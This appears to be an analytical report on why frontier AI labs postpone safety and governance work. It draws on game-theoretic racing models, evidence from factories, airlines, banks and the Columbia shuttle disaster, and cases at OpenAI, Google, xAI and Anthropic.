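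The models also differ on very large dangers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough danger rules out endless racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race in which coming first brings a sizeable advantage. The fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting so much that players deploy as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe. So even a very large danger may not make labs slow down by themselves.

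### The prize and the danger to others

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons a lab might go faster than the industry would collectively choose. One is competition for commercial leadership, in which an early lab takes the prize from its rivals. The other is the hazard externality, meaning that a catastrophe at one lab would destroy what all the labs have built.

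The model has three labs and covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Gan then removes the contest and the externality in turn. The table shows the results when racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The 37-month figure in the second row is calculated from Gan's equations.

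| What labs take into account | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete for the prize and count a third of the danger they add | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize, and they count a third of the danger they add | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
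| One rule sets the same share for all, to maximise their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan also calculates how much one more month of delay must improve safety before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule, the month only has to make up for receiving the profits later, so it must lower cumulative hazard, the total danger over the takeoff period, by 0.25 percent. A racing lab needs a reduction of 8.3 percent, of which discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

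The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, while removing the externality first leaves only 39 percent for the contest to explain. The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take bigger risks for any prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the full-speed risk is 25 percent.

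These figures all come from a scenario and are not estimates of the actual risk. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to spend half their compute on research. Because Gan assumes a fast race and then looks for what could explain it, the model can't show that real labs are racing for these reasons. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality alone make labs race faster than Gan assumes, so the contest isn't needed to explain their speed.

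### Why extra safety work may speed up the race

Suppose a rule makes every lab in Gan's model raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent. If the labs left capability research at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent, according to the model's equations. But safer development makes speed less dangerous, so the labs raise capability research to 75 percent, and the chance falls only to 53.6 percent. If a common rule also governs capability research, the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

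The labs in this example leave no compute for customers, since the 25 and 75 percent shares use all of it. This is possible because Gan leaves revenue during the takeoff period out of their goals. A real lab has to pay for its chips and probably couldn't speed up as much, so the model likely overstates how much of the gain racing would undo. Still, a safety budget with no limit on speed may achieve less than it seems to. Gan expects that the White House accord won't slow the race because it sets no such limit.

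One lab's restraint also achieves less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one from binding all three. UChicago News reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing as well if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, but by speeding up if it is small.

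### The commercial case for safety

In practice, safety can help a lab win, although the two compete in all these models. A bank that gives an AI system access to its customers' accounts has good reason to pay more for one that won't leak their data. Many researchers would rather work for a lab they consider responsible, and a government can refuse a licence or a contract to a careless lab. An incident can also lead to lawsuits, drive away customers and take up months of the leaders' time.

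The hypothetical security upgrade described earlier was worth $60 million to the lab alone, even if its leaders cared only about profit. When an upgrade costs less than it is worth to the lab, postponing it is a mistake, even under competition. Labs sometimes accept delays for safety. Gan notes that Anthropic's share-sale filing describes delaying releases and initially limiting who could use new models so that safety measures could keep up.

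The commercial case for safety work is much stronger for some harms than for others. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets help discipline companies over product accidents and small risks, but provide too little discipline over catastrophes that hit people who aren't customers. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in this argument.) A company can lose no more than it owns, so a lab worth $1 trillion would bear at most a tenth of a $10 trillion disaster. Safety research also helps rivals who didn't pay for it. A disaster at one lab could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, so each lab gets only part of the benefit of protecting that reputation.

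A lab therefore has good commercial reasons to make its products reliable and to protect valuable models from theft. It has much weaker commercial reasons to study how to control AI systems that don't exist yet, or to plan for an emergency that mostly threatens people outside the lab.

A stronger claim is that commercial incentives determine how much a lab spends on safety. A profit-seeking lab spends on safety until the next dollar would return less than a dollar in sales or avoided losses. Suppose the lab would stop at $500 million, and a charity pays for $50 million of the same work. The lab can cut its own spending by $50 million without changing the total. To raise the total, outsiders would have to make incidents more expensive for the lab, for instance through liability laws, or pay for work that no lab would do for profit.

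The argument is a useful warning to donors, but it assumes that leaders know what safety work is worth to the lab and act on that knowledge. If leaders never saw the estimate of theft risk, their lab may spend much less on safety than would be profitable, and a donor could raise that spending by paying for the estimate. Some leaders and staff also care about safety for its own sake, and might use the money they save to do more safety work.

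### Should society want some of the work to wait?

Even a planner who cared about everyone would postpone some safety research, because it may be easier later. To learn how an AI system might deceive its developers, researchers need a system that can deceive well, and they may learn little about later models from experiments on a weaker one. Early work may also target the wrong problem if later models work differently from today's.

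Better AI tools are another reason to wait. Suppose a study would take a researcher twelve months now but only three months with the AI tools available in a year. Waiting delays the result by three months, from month 12 to month 15, and frees nine months of the researcher's time for other work. If nothing dangerous happens during the delay, starting now wastes researcher time that is already scarce.

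These arguments apply much more to research than to other safety work. A lab can decide now who may shut down a model outside working hours, and its auditors can already check whether staff follow the access rules. Delaying security work is also risky, because someone could steal the current model before next year's exists. Leaders who delay an emergency plan because "we'll have better tools later" are applying a good argument about research to work that doesn't depend on those tools.

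Even for research, cheap AI labour helps safety only if a lab uses it for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition pushes both human and AI labour towards capabilities. It also argues that much safety research can succeed only if developers can stop or steer development in response to its findings. A lab that leaves its safety work until the middle of a race may have neither the labour nor the time to do it.

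Some steps also take months however much labour a lab has. It may have to build a secure facility, wait for officials to vet new staff, or agree on emergency procedures with a government. AI can write an application to a ministry overnight, but the lab still has to wait for a reply. A lab also can't shorten an experiment that tracks how a system behaves over six months of use.

Long lead times are especially harmful when danger rises quickly near the end. In Gan's scenario, capability takes about 15 of the 18 months to reach its halfway point, and three-quarters of the danger comes after that. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and is useless until finished. The table, calculated from the scenario's equations, shows how much of the full-speed danger it would be ready in time for.

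| Work starts | Safeguard is ready | Danger still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 6 | 97% |
| Month 6 | Month 12 | 89% |
| Month 9 | Month 15 | 76% |
| Month 11 | Month 17 | 48% |
| Month 12 | Month 18 | 0% |

Waiting for the first six months does little harm, and much better tools could easily justify it. Waiting from month 9 to month 12 makes the safeguard worthless. The lab would therefore need to know how far through the takeoff period it was. The forecasts that Gan cites have medians of 9 to 18 months for the length of the whole period, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. If the takeoff lasts ten years, starting early wastes effort that later tools would have saved, but a lab that plans to start in month 9 will never build the safeguard if the takeoff is over by then.

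### Who should pay, and how early

Society also has to decide what to give up for more safety compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. At the allocation Gan tests, a unit taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But slower progress also delays better models, and the lab has to wait longer before it finishes capability research and can use those chips to serve customers.

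If customers could use nearly all the compute at that point, the delay would hurt the lab more than taking compute from customers would. If they could use less than 63.5 percent of it, capability research should give up compute too. The answer also depends on research's current share of compute. If that share is above about 64 percent, taking some away causes so little delay that it always hurts the lab less than taking compute from customers. Since paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. However, the remaining 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64 percent.

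In Gan's model, the early spending that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 58 to 51 percent starts with more than a third of compute going to safety, taken from customer services. That share falls to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Customers lose about two months' worth of services, the same as with a fixed share, but the fixed share leaves the chance of catastrophe nearly 7 percentage points higher because it puts too little into safety at the start. A lab with a fixed share as company policy would still be far safer in this scenario than one that stayed at 5 percent.

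Doing safety work early is better mainly because it takes less value away from customers. By month 15, compute has grown nearly sixfold and models have improved, so each percentage point of compute is worth about four times as much to customers as it was at the start. Early work also protects against more danger, but this matters less, since work finished by month 15 still protects against about three-quarters of it, as the table shows. The case for starting early therefore depends heavily on how society values customers' services at different times, which is a choice rather than a fact about AI safety.

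### Testing the assumptions

The case for waiting assumes that safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, while Gan's baseline holds its productivity constant. Gan calculates that reversing the result, so that a lab should put relatively more compute into safety later, would require productivity to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month and by more than about threefold over the takeoff period. Even if productivity rose tenfold as models improved, as Gan assumes for capability research, the result would still hold throughout the baseline scenario by the paper's own condition. Most of the rise would come in the last few months, when little time remains to benefit from it.

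The 5.5 percent requirement disappears if learning depends on the amount of compute as well as its share, because compute growth helps safety research as much as it helps customers. A large rise in productivity could then be enough to justify waiting. Nobody has measured either quantity well, so it is reasonable to doubt that early spending is always best.

Safety research can also make models more capable, for instance by making them better at following instructions. Gan tests how well a regulator would do by fixing constant shares before knowing how safety research works. Without this spillover, not knowing raises risk by less than 0.3 percentage points compared with the best constant shares on the same list of options. With it, the increase is as high as 5.9 points when the budget is two months of lost services. Research with this spillover brings better models sooner, so customers lose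 less and a regulator who knew this could fit more safety work into the same budget. Uncertainty about which problem to work on may therefore be a weaker reason to delay than it seems, at least for research that doesn't also speed up capabilities.

Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control helps make its successors safe. If the danger continues, the chosen constant shares leave a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe. Early spending is still better in that case, but the low risks in the main results depend on the danger ending.

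Slowing down helps only if researchers learn enough in the extra time. If safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as in the baseline, slowing capability research by itself raises the danger, because the world spends longer with dangerous models and learns little about them. A leader who thinks today's safety research achieves almost nothing could therefore reject a slowdown without being selfish or distracted. But that leader should also be trying to find research that works better, which takes time too.

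### Telling strategy from inattention

If a lab postpones the same security upgrade twice, its leaders may have weighed the upgrade against a rival's launch and chosen to wait, or they may never have properly considered it. Outsiders can't tell which from the delay alone.

One way to tell whether leaders have neglected an upgrade or deliberately postponed it is to give them a reminder or a few spare engineers. This should get the upgrade started if they had overlooked it or had nobody to do it. Leaders who are waiting on purpose will probably accept the figures, still say no, and move the engineers to the launch.

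If a lab is delaying safety work deliberately, someone there should also be able to say what it is waiting for and who will notice when that happens. Work should start when AI tools are good enough if leaders are waiting for better ones, or when the lab's lead is comfortable if they are afraid of losing it. If the condition is met and work still doesn't start, inattention is the more likely explanation, whatever reason the leaders first gave.

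The timing of a delay can mislead, though, because a rival's launch makes slowing down a greater competitive disadvantage and makes executives busier at the same time. A quiet month with the rival still close behind is more informative. Leaders who were merely too busy now have time for the upgrade, but those who were worried about the rival have as much reason to postpone it as before.

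## Does pressure erode safety work in other industries?

Older industries offer a better test of these explanations than any single delay at a lab, because thousands of firms have recorded injuries, crashes and bad loans for decades. Researchers can compare firms under pressure with similar firms under less pressure.

### Firms short of money

Factory safety work, such as training and machine upkeep, resembles a lab's non-urgent work because it costs money now, while its benefits come slowly and are hard for managers to measure. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US injury records from 25,380 workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 firms they belonged to. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or 22 percent of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the next year.

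Debt might not be the cause of the injuries, since a fast-growing firm may both borrow heavily and hire inexperienced workers. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A temporary tax cut in 2004 let firms bring foreign profits home cheaply. The credit crisis reduced cash at firms whose debts happened to fall due in 2008. Rising oil prices gave oil companies more cash, which they could spend at their non-oil workplaces. Injury rates fell where firms had more cash and rose where they had less.

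They estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow would change injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. The 11.9 percent figure, from the credit crisis, looks too high, because the numbers in their accepted manuscript work out to about 9 percent. In the tax and credit events, firms' cash flow changed by only about 30 percent of a standard deviation, so injuries changed by closer to 3 percent.

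The three tests have different weaknesses. In the credit crisis test, injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were moving differently before the crisis began, and the oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. Flaws this different are unlikely to have all biased the results in the same direction. The evidence on cash reserves is weaker. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but the relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so well-run firms may simply have had both more cash and fewer injuries. They also cite an earlier, smaller study by Filer and Golbe, which found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt.

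Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries rose after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors pushed them to cut costs. Cohn and Wardlaw also describe the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. Federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. BP had owned the Lima refinery when that site escaped the capability trap in the 1990s, but Lima's success evidently didn't protect Texas City.

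Safety can also worsen when money is plentiful. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines using swings in world metal prices, which no single mine controlled. Higher prices substantially raised injury rates and violations of safety rules. A boom gives a mine more cash to spend on safety, but it also makes every hour of digging more valuable, and the second effect was usually larger. Extra cash that came without making digging more profitable lowered injury rates.

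These mines are probably a better guide to frontier labs than the indebted factories are, because the labs have both money and customers waiting. However, digging faster is itself dangerous, so hurried work rather than postponed safety work may have caused some of the extra injuries.

### Firms close to a target

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found higher injury rates at firms that met or barely beat analysts' earnings forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. This suggests that a lack of money isn't the whole explanation, since the firms with the worst results should then have the most injuries.

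OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that just met their earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms. The injury rate was therefore about 12 percent higher at the firms that just met their forecasts. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 firms, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), MEC&F Expert Engineers' repost of the researchers' own article.

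Employees at the firms with extra injuries also produced more, and managers there cut discretionary spending. That category includes training and oversight but also much else, so the data don't show how much safety spending fell. The researchers also couldn't see which managers were straining to reach a forecast. A rush of orders late in the year could lift a firm just over its forecast and tire out its workers even if no manager was trying to meet the forecast.

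The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts. Caskey and Ozel suggest in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that these conditions make the cost of injuries harder to overlook, which would fit the limited-attention explanation. But a manager who already considered that cost would also take more care when it was higher, so the pattern doesn't show whether managers overlook the cost of injuries or knowingly accept it.

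Analysts may also help workplace safety, as they seemed to help research and development. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on investor calls.

### Do airlines cut safety when profits fall?

Airlines resemble AI labs more than factories do, because their worst failures are rare and hurt customers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) predicted about 7 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

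The basic estimate is imprecise because the airlines averaged only 1.3 accidents a year each. It became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own history, so good management is unlikely to be the only reason that profits and safety go together. The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. Regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or those airlines may have found it easier to borrow in a bad year.

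Rose also examined less serious incidents, which are more common. At smaller airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin predicted 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. But smaller airlines with more working capital, a form of financial slack, reported more incidents, which Rose found hard to explain. Careful airlines may report more of what goes wrong, so incident counts are a poor measure of safety.

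The management scholar Peter Madsen studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 and reached a different conclusion. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were very close to its target. Each 10 percent deviation from the target, in either direction, lowered the likelihood of an accident by 7 percent. The 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Madsen seems to have inferred the targets from airlines' recent results, and managers may have had different targets.

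The two studies agree about an airline having an unusually good year but disagree about one having a terrible year. If an airline's margin falls from its usual 5 percent to a loss of 2 percent, Rose's basic estimate implies about 7 percent more accidents, while Madsen's implies fewer. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* supports Madsen, arguing that managers become more cautious when profits fall short of what they aimed for, though it also accepts that low margins tend to harm safety.

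Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Rose fitted a straight line, which can't show a peak in the middle, and most of Rose's data come from before 1978, when the US government still controlled fares and routes. Madsen's result also resembles that of Caskey and Ozel, who studied different industries and used a different measure of harm. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that a target within reach adds a danger separate from any shortage of money.

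Airlines competed much harder after the government stopped controlling fares, yet Rose found no rise in accident risk. But the federal safety regulator kept its powers after 1978, so airlines competed on fares while all were bound by the same safety rules. Nor does the finding show that competition improves safety. The economist Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, which he attributes to market failures.

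### Banks that grow too fast

The best evidence on the effects of growth comes from lending. *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2018) covers publicly traded US banks from 1973 to 2014. It ranks banks by their loan growth over three years and compares the top quarter with the bottom quarter. Over the next three years, the fast growers' shares returned over 12 percentage points less than the slow growers' and had a higher risk of crashing.

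At first the fast-growing banks looked healthier than the slow-growing ones, because they earned more on their assets and set aside less money for bad loans. By the third year after the growth spurt, they were earning less and setting aside more. A new loan brings in interest at once but may take years to go bad, so a growing bank has something like the grace period in the capability trap.

Mergers didn't account for the result, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no similar decline after banks acquired loans through mergers. Many banks grew quickly in one period and slowly in another, so the pattern doesn't come from a fixed group of reckless banks. The pattern also didn't depend on the state of the national or regional economy.

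Fahlenbrach and colleagues favour overoptimism as the explanation. In their account, a bank finds a real opportunity, lends successfully, and then overestimates how far that success will continue. If the bankers had known the loans were risky and accounted for them properly, they would have set aside more money for losses, not less. Stock analysts were also too optimistic about the fast-growing banks.

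Inattention could produce the same accounts, because a banker who never reads a loan file and one who reads it too hopefully will both set aside too little for losses. The analysts' mistake suggests overoptimism, since they weren't busy approving loans. But analysts rely on figures from the banks, so managers could also have misled them by deliberately under-reporting. The study therefore gives good evidence that growth leads the people in charge to overlook risk, but weaker evidence on whether they were too busy or too confident.

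An hour of meeting time would help a banker who had no time to read the loan file, but a confident banker could use that hour to approve more loans. A confident banker needs someone with a different view and the standing to object, which is one reason researchers have studied banks' risk officers.

### Columbia: the budget and the date

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces how NASA came to fly with a problem it had known about for two decades.

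The shuttle programme lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in ten years, while NASA as a whole lost 13 percent. From 1994, the White House budget office required NASA to cover cost overruns on the International Space Station from its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. The shuttle workforce fell from about 30,100 people in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. NASA also put off safety upgrades, partly because nobody had decided how long the shuttle would keep flying.

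In 2001, NASA set February 19, 2004 as the date for completing the main American part of the International Space Station. The date was realistic at first. But the station was already late and over budget, and NASA feared that it would lose the support of the White House and Congress if it missed the new target. NASA kept the date as delays accumulated, until it needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

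The leaders became preoccupied with the launch date. Each month, the programme managers briefed the head of NASA, usually devoting more than half of their slides to the days left in the schedule. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. By December 2002 the managers forecast that the launch would be one to two months late, but the official target stayed the same. Staff worked through holidays and skipped or deferred some tests.

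Seven flight controllers on Columbia's last mission lacked current certification. Even with access to documents and witnesses, the investigators couldn't tell whether managers had knowingly accepted the delay in recertifying them or been too busy to notice it.

Senior NASA managers denied that there was undue pressure, but employees in both programmes described a great deal of it, and the Board sided with the employees. A deadline and a shrinking budget created this pressure. None of it came from a commercial rival, and NASA's race with the Soviet Union had ended more than a decade earlier.

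### How the foam warnings lost their place

The shuttle's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, but debris hit the shuttle on every flight. NASA normally recorded serious cases as in-flight anomalies, which called for an explanation or a fix. Over the years, its managers required less and less before allowing another flight.

| Date | What happened | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
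| December 1988 | Debris knocked off a heat-shield tile and nearly let heat burn through | Had the crew inspect the damage in orbit, then switched to a better material |
| January 1992 | Foam left two holes in the tank's insulation | Flew the next mission before closing the anomaly |
| June 1992 | Foam came off near the struts that hold the shuttle to the tank | Called it an "accepted risk" |
| November 1997 | Foam damaged more of the heat shield than usual | Tried fixes over nine flights, then accepted the usual level of damage |
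| October 2002 | Foam from near the struts gouged a booster rocket | Assigned it as an "action", due after the next launch |

The last change was the most damaging. Foam from that part of the tank had never before received a label below "anomaly". The due date then slipped past Columbia's launch as well. Because the rules didn't require managers to discuss an "action" before a flight, the documents for Columbia's launch review contain nothing about the foam.

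Some of the reassurance was based on a faulty calculation. Before the flight that preceded Columbia's, NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. The office had left out several known losses and all the flights without usable pictures. Investigators later found that foam came off that area on about 10 percent of missions.

Foam struck Columbia's wing 82 seconds after liftoff, and engineers saw it on film the next day. Managers declined to request pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, mostly asked what the strike would mean for the next launch. In an email, Ham called the earlier case for flying with the foam problem "lousy", but had attended the meeting that accepted it and had not objected.

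Hindsight makes warnings easy to find, and one accident can't show how often schedule pressure leads to disaster. But the charts, emails and changing labels date from before the accident, so they are unusually direct evidence for a sequence that research on attention mostly has to assume, in which a problem gets a milder name, drops off an agenda and so never reaches a decision.

### The independent technical authority

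NASA had already tried to fix this after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. A presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and each space centre kept safety staff who answered to its own director. By 2003, the old habits had returned, much as firms' attention to safety fades with time after a serious error.

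The Columbia investigators recommended a stronger body, an independent technical authority funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical standards, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. The shuttle's managers could then not have downgraded the October 2002 foam loss on their own.

NASA set up an authority of this kind but soon changed it under a new administrator, Michael Griffin. Technical authority now ran through the space centres' engineering departments, still outside the shuttle programme's management. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery before a further redesign of the tank's foam. Griffin overruled them, reasoning partly that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery landed safely.

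The reform had helped warnings get through, but engineers still did not make the final decision. In 2002, a label had hidden a foam problem. In 2006, the head of the agency heard the objection, answered it and took responsibility for the risk. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. Even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

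### What carries over to AI labs

Like NASA, AI labs have launch dates that many people watch, and their worst failures are too rare to give much feedback. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its two accidents, and managers took the safe landings as evidence that foam strikes were harmless. A lab that releases model after model without a catastrophe could wrongly conclude that it doesn't need a safeguard it keeps postponing.

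These effect sizes don't carry over to AI labs, which have nothing like injury counts from which to estimate their own. Most factory safety work also protects employees, who can leave or demand higher pay if the work is dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each extra injury cost a firm about $99,000. If firms under pressure neglect a harm that costs them this much, a lab has even less reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on outsiders.

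Airlines and factories also work under long-established regulation, and inspectors can punish a firm that falls below a fixed standard. This probably limits how far safety can slip in a bad year, and may be why Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest carriers. Labs have no comparable inspectors, so their safety work may vary more with the pressure on them.

NASA's engineers knew what a hole in the heat shield would do, but they misjudged whether foam could make one. They also had a written rule against debris, so investigators could later measure how far the agency had departed from it. But researchers don't yet agree on how an advanced AI system would fail or which warning signs would come first. Labs can measure their own departures against capability thresholds, but each lab writes its own thresholds and can change them.

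## What safety and governance work have AI labs put off?

Outsiders can compare a lab's public promises with what it did later and listen to people who have worked there, but they can't go through its files as investigators went through NASA's after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Most of the known cases of postponed work come from OpenAI, many of whose former safety staff have spoken publicly.

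### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. No product launch depended on the team's work, because systems that capable did not exist.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later reported that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest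 hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the promised 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, the allocation was on schedule when OpenAI disbanded the team.

The pledge also covered a fixed amount of compute, 20 percent of what OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, that amount would have been 2.5 percent of its total three years later.

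OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. When Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They emphasized testing models in development much more than theories about controlling later ones. That may be a sensible research strategy, but it also moves effort from work without a deadline to work that has one.

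An OpenAI employee who posts as roon gave a different reply in 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, saying that the alignment team still exists, is among the company's largest research programmes and those with the most compute, and looks for deceptive behaviour in models as Superalignment did. Mowshowitz accepts that this work is useful but thinks it mostly improves current and near-future models, and that OpenAI broke its promise. Roon and Kahn's sources could both be right, since roon was describing 2026 and they were describing 2023.

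The evidence for the shortfall is fairly strong, but that for its cause is weaker. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

In either case, the requests reached the right executives, who turned them down, so inattention is a poor explanation. A shortage of chips fits better, but the executives may instead have considered this team's work less important. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know whether the executives refused nearly every team at OpenAI or mostly this one.

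### Tests before a launch

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, relayed claims that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before its May 2024 launch. OpenAI told The Washington Post that year that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

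That reply is plausible, because the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing was done. Thirty people working for nine days put in 270 days of work, while five people working for 40 days put in 200. But extra people can't speed up every discovery. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

OpenAI's staff did run the urgent tests. But a team needs good tests built months ahead to test a new model properly in days. Without them, it must rush or delay the launch. The nine hectic days may be a sign that the lab had put off this earlier work, although staff would also have had to rush if executives had moved the launch forward to get ahead of a rival. The claims about testing come mostly from anonymous staff, who saw the rush but may not have known the reason for it.

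### Late safety documents

Delays in publishing documents are easier to verify because anyone can compare the dates. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and other companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to be open about how they applied them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a short account of the model and its safety tests, until about three weeks later. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. It also launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report, which it published in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report at all.

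Google explained that its first release was experimental, and OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both labels may have been accurate, but they also exempted the models from each company's usual practice. Similarly, a foam strike was left off the agenda for Columbia's launch review because it had been classified as an "action."

Limited attention is the most likely reason for late model cards, because customers are waiting for the model and almost nobody is waiting for its card. A card takes few people and hardly any chips, so a lack of spare capacity is an unlikely cause. Competition doesn't explain much either, since a summary of tests gives away little to rivals. However, a card can also be late because the tests behind it are unfinished, which would be more serious.

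### Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, previously committed the company to hold back a model that crossed a capability threshold until the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but it calls the goals nonbinding targets.

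The company gave its reasons in the policy. It doubted that one developer could meet the highest requirements alone, and it argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's policy change is the clearest example of competition as an explanation, because the company itself gives competition as a reason and the policy is public. Under the old policy, an unfinished safeguard could hold up a valuable model, which gave executives a strong reason to finish it. Under the new one, missing a target is only embarrassing, so the hardest safeguards became easier to put off. The change doesn't show that Anthropic has postponed any particular safeguard.

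Anthropic can reasonably argue that changing a promise it can't keep is more honest than quietly breaking it. But if neglect means failing to follow a published plan, a lab can easily avoid the charge by rewriting the plan.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes and to design ways of containing them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. The company described the change as streamlining before a share sale, according to the report as relayed in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026).

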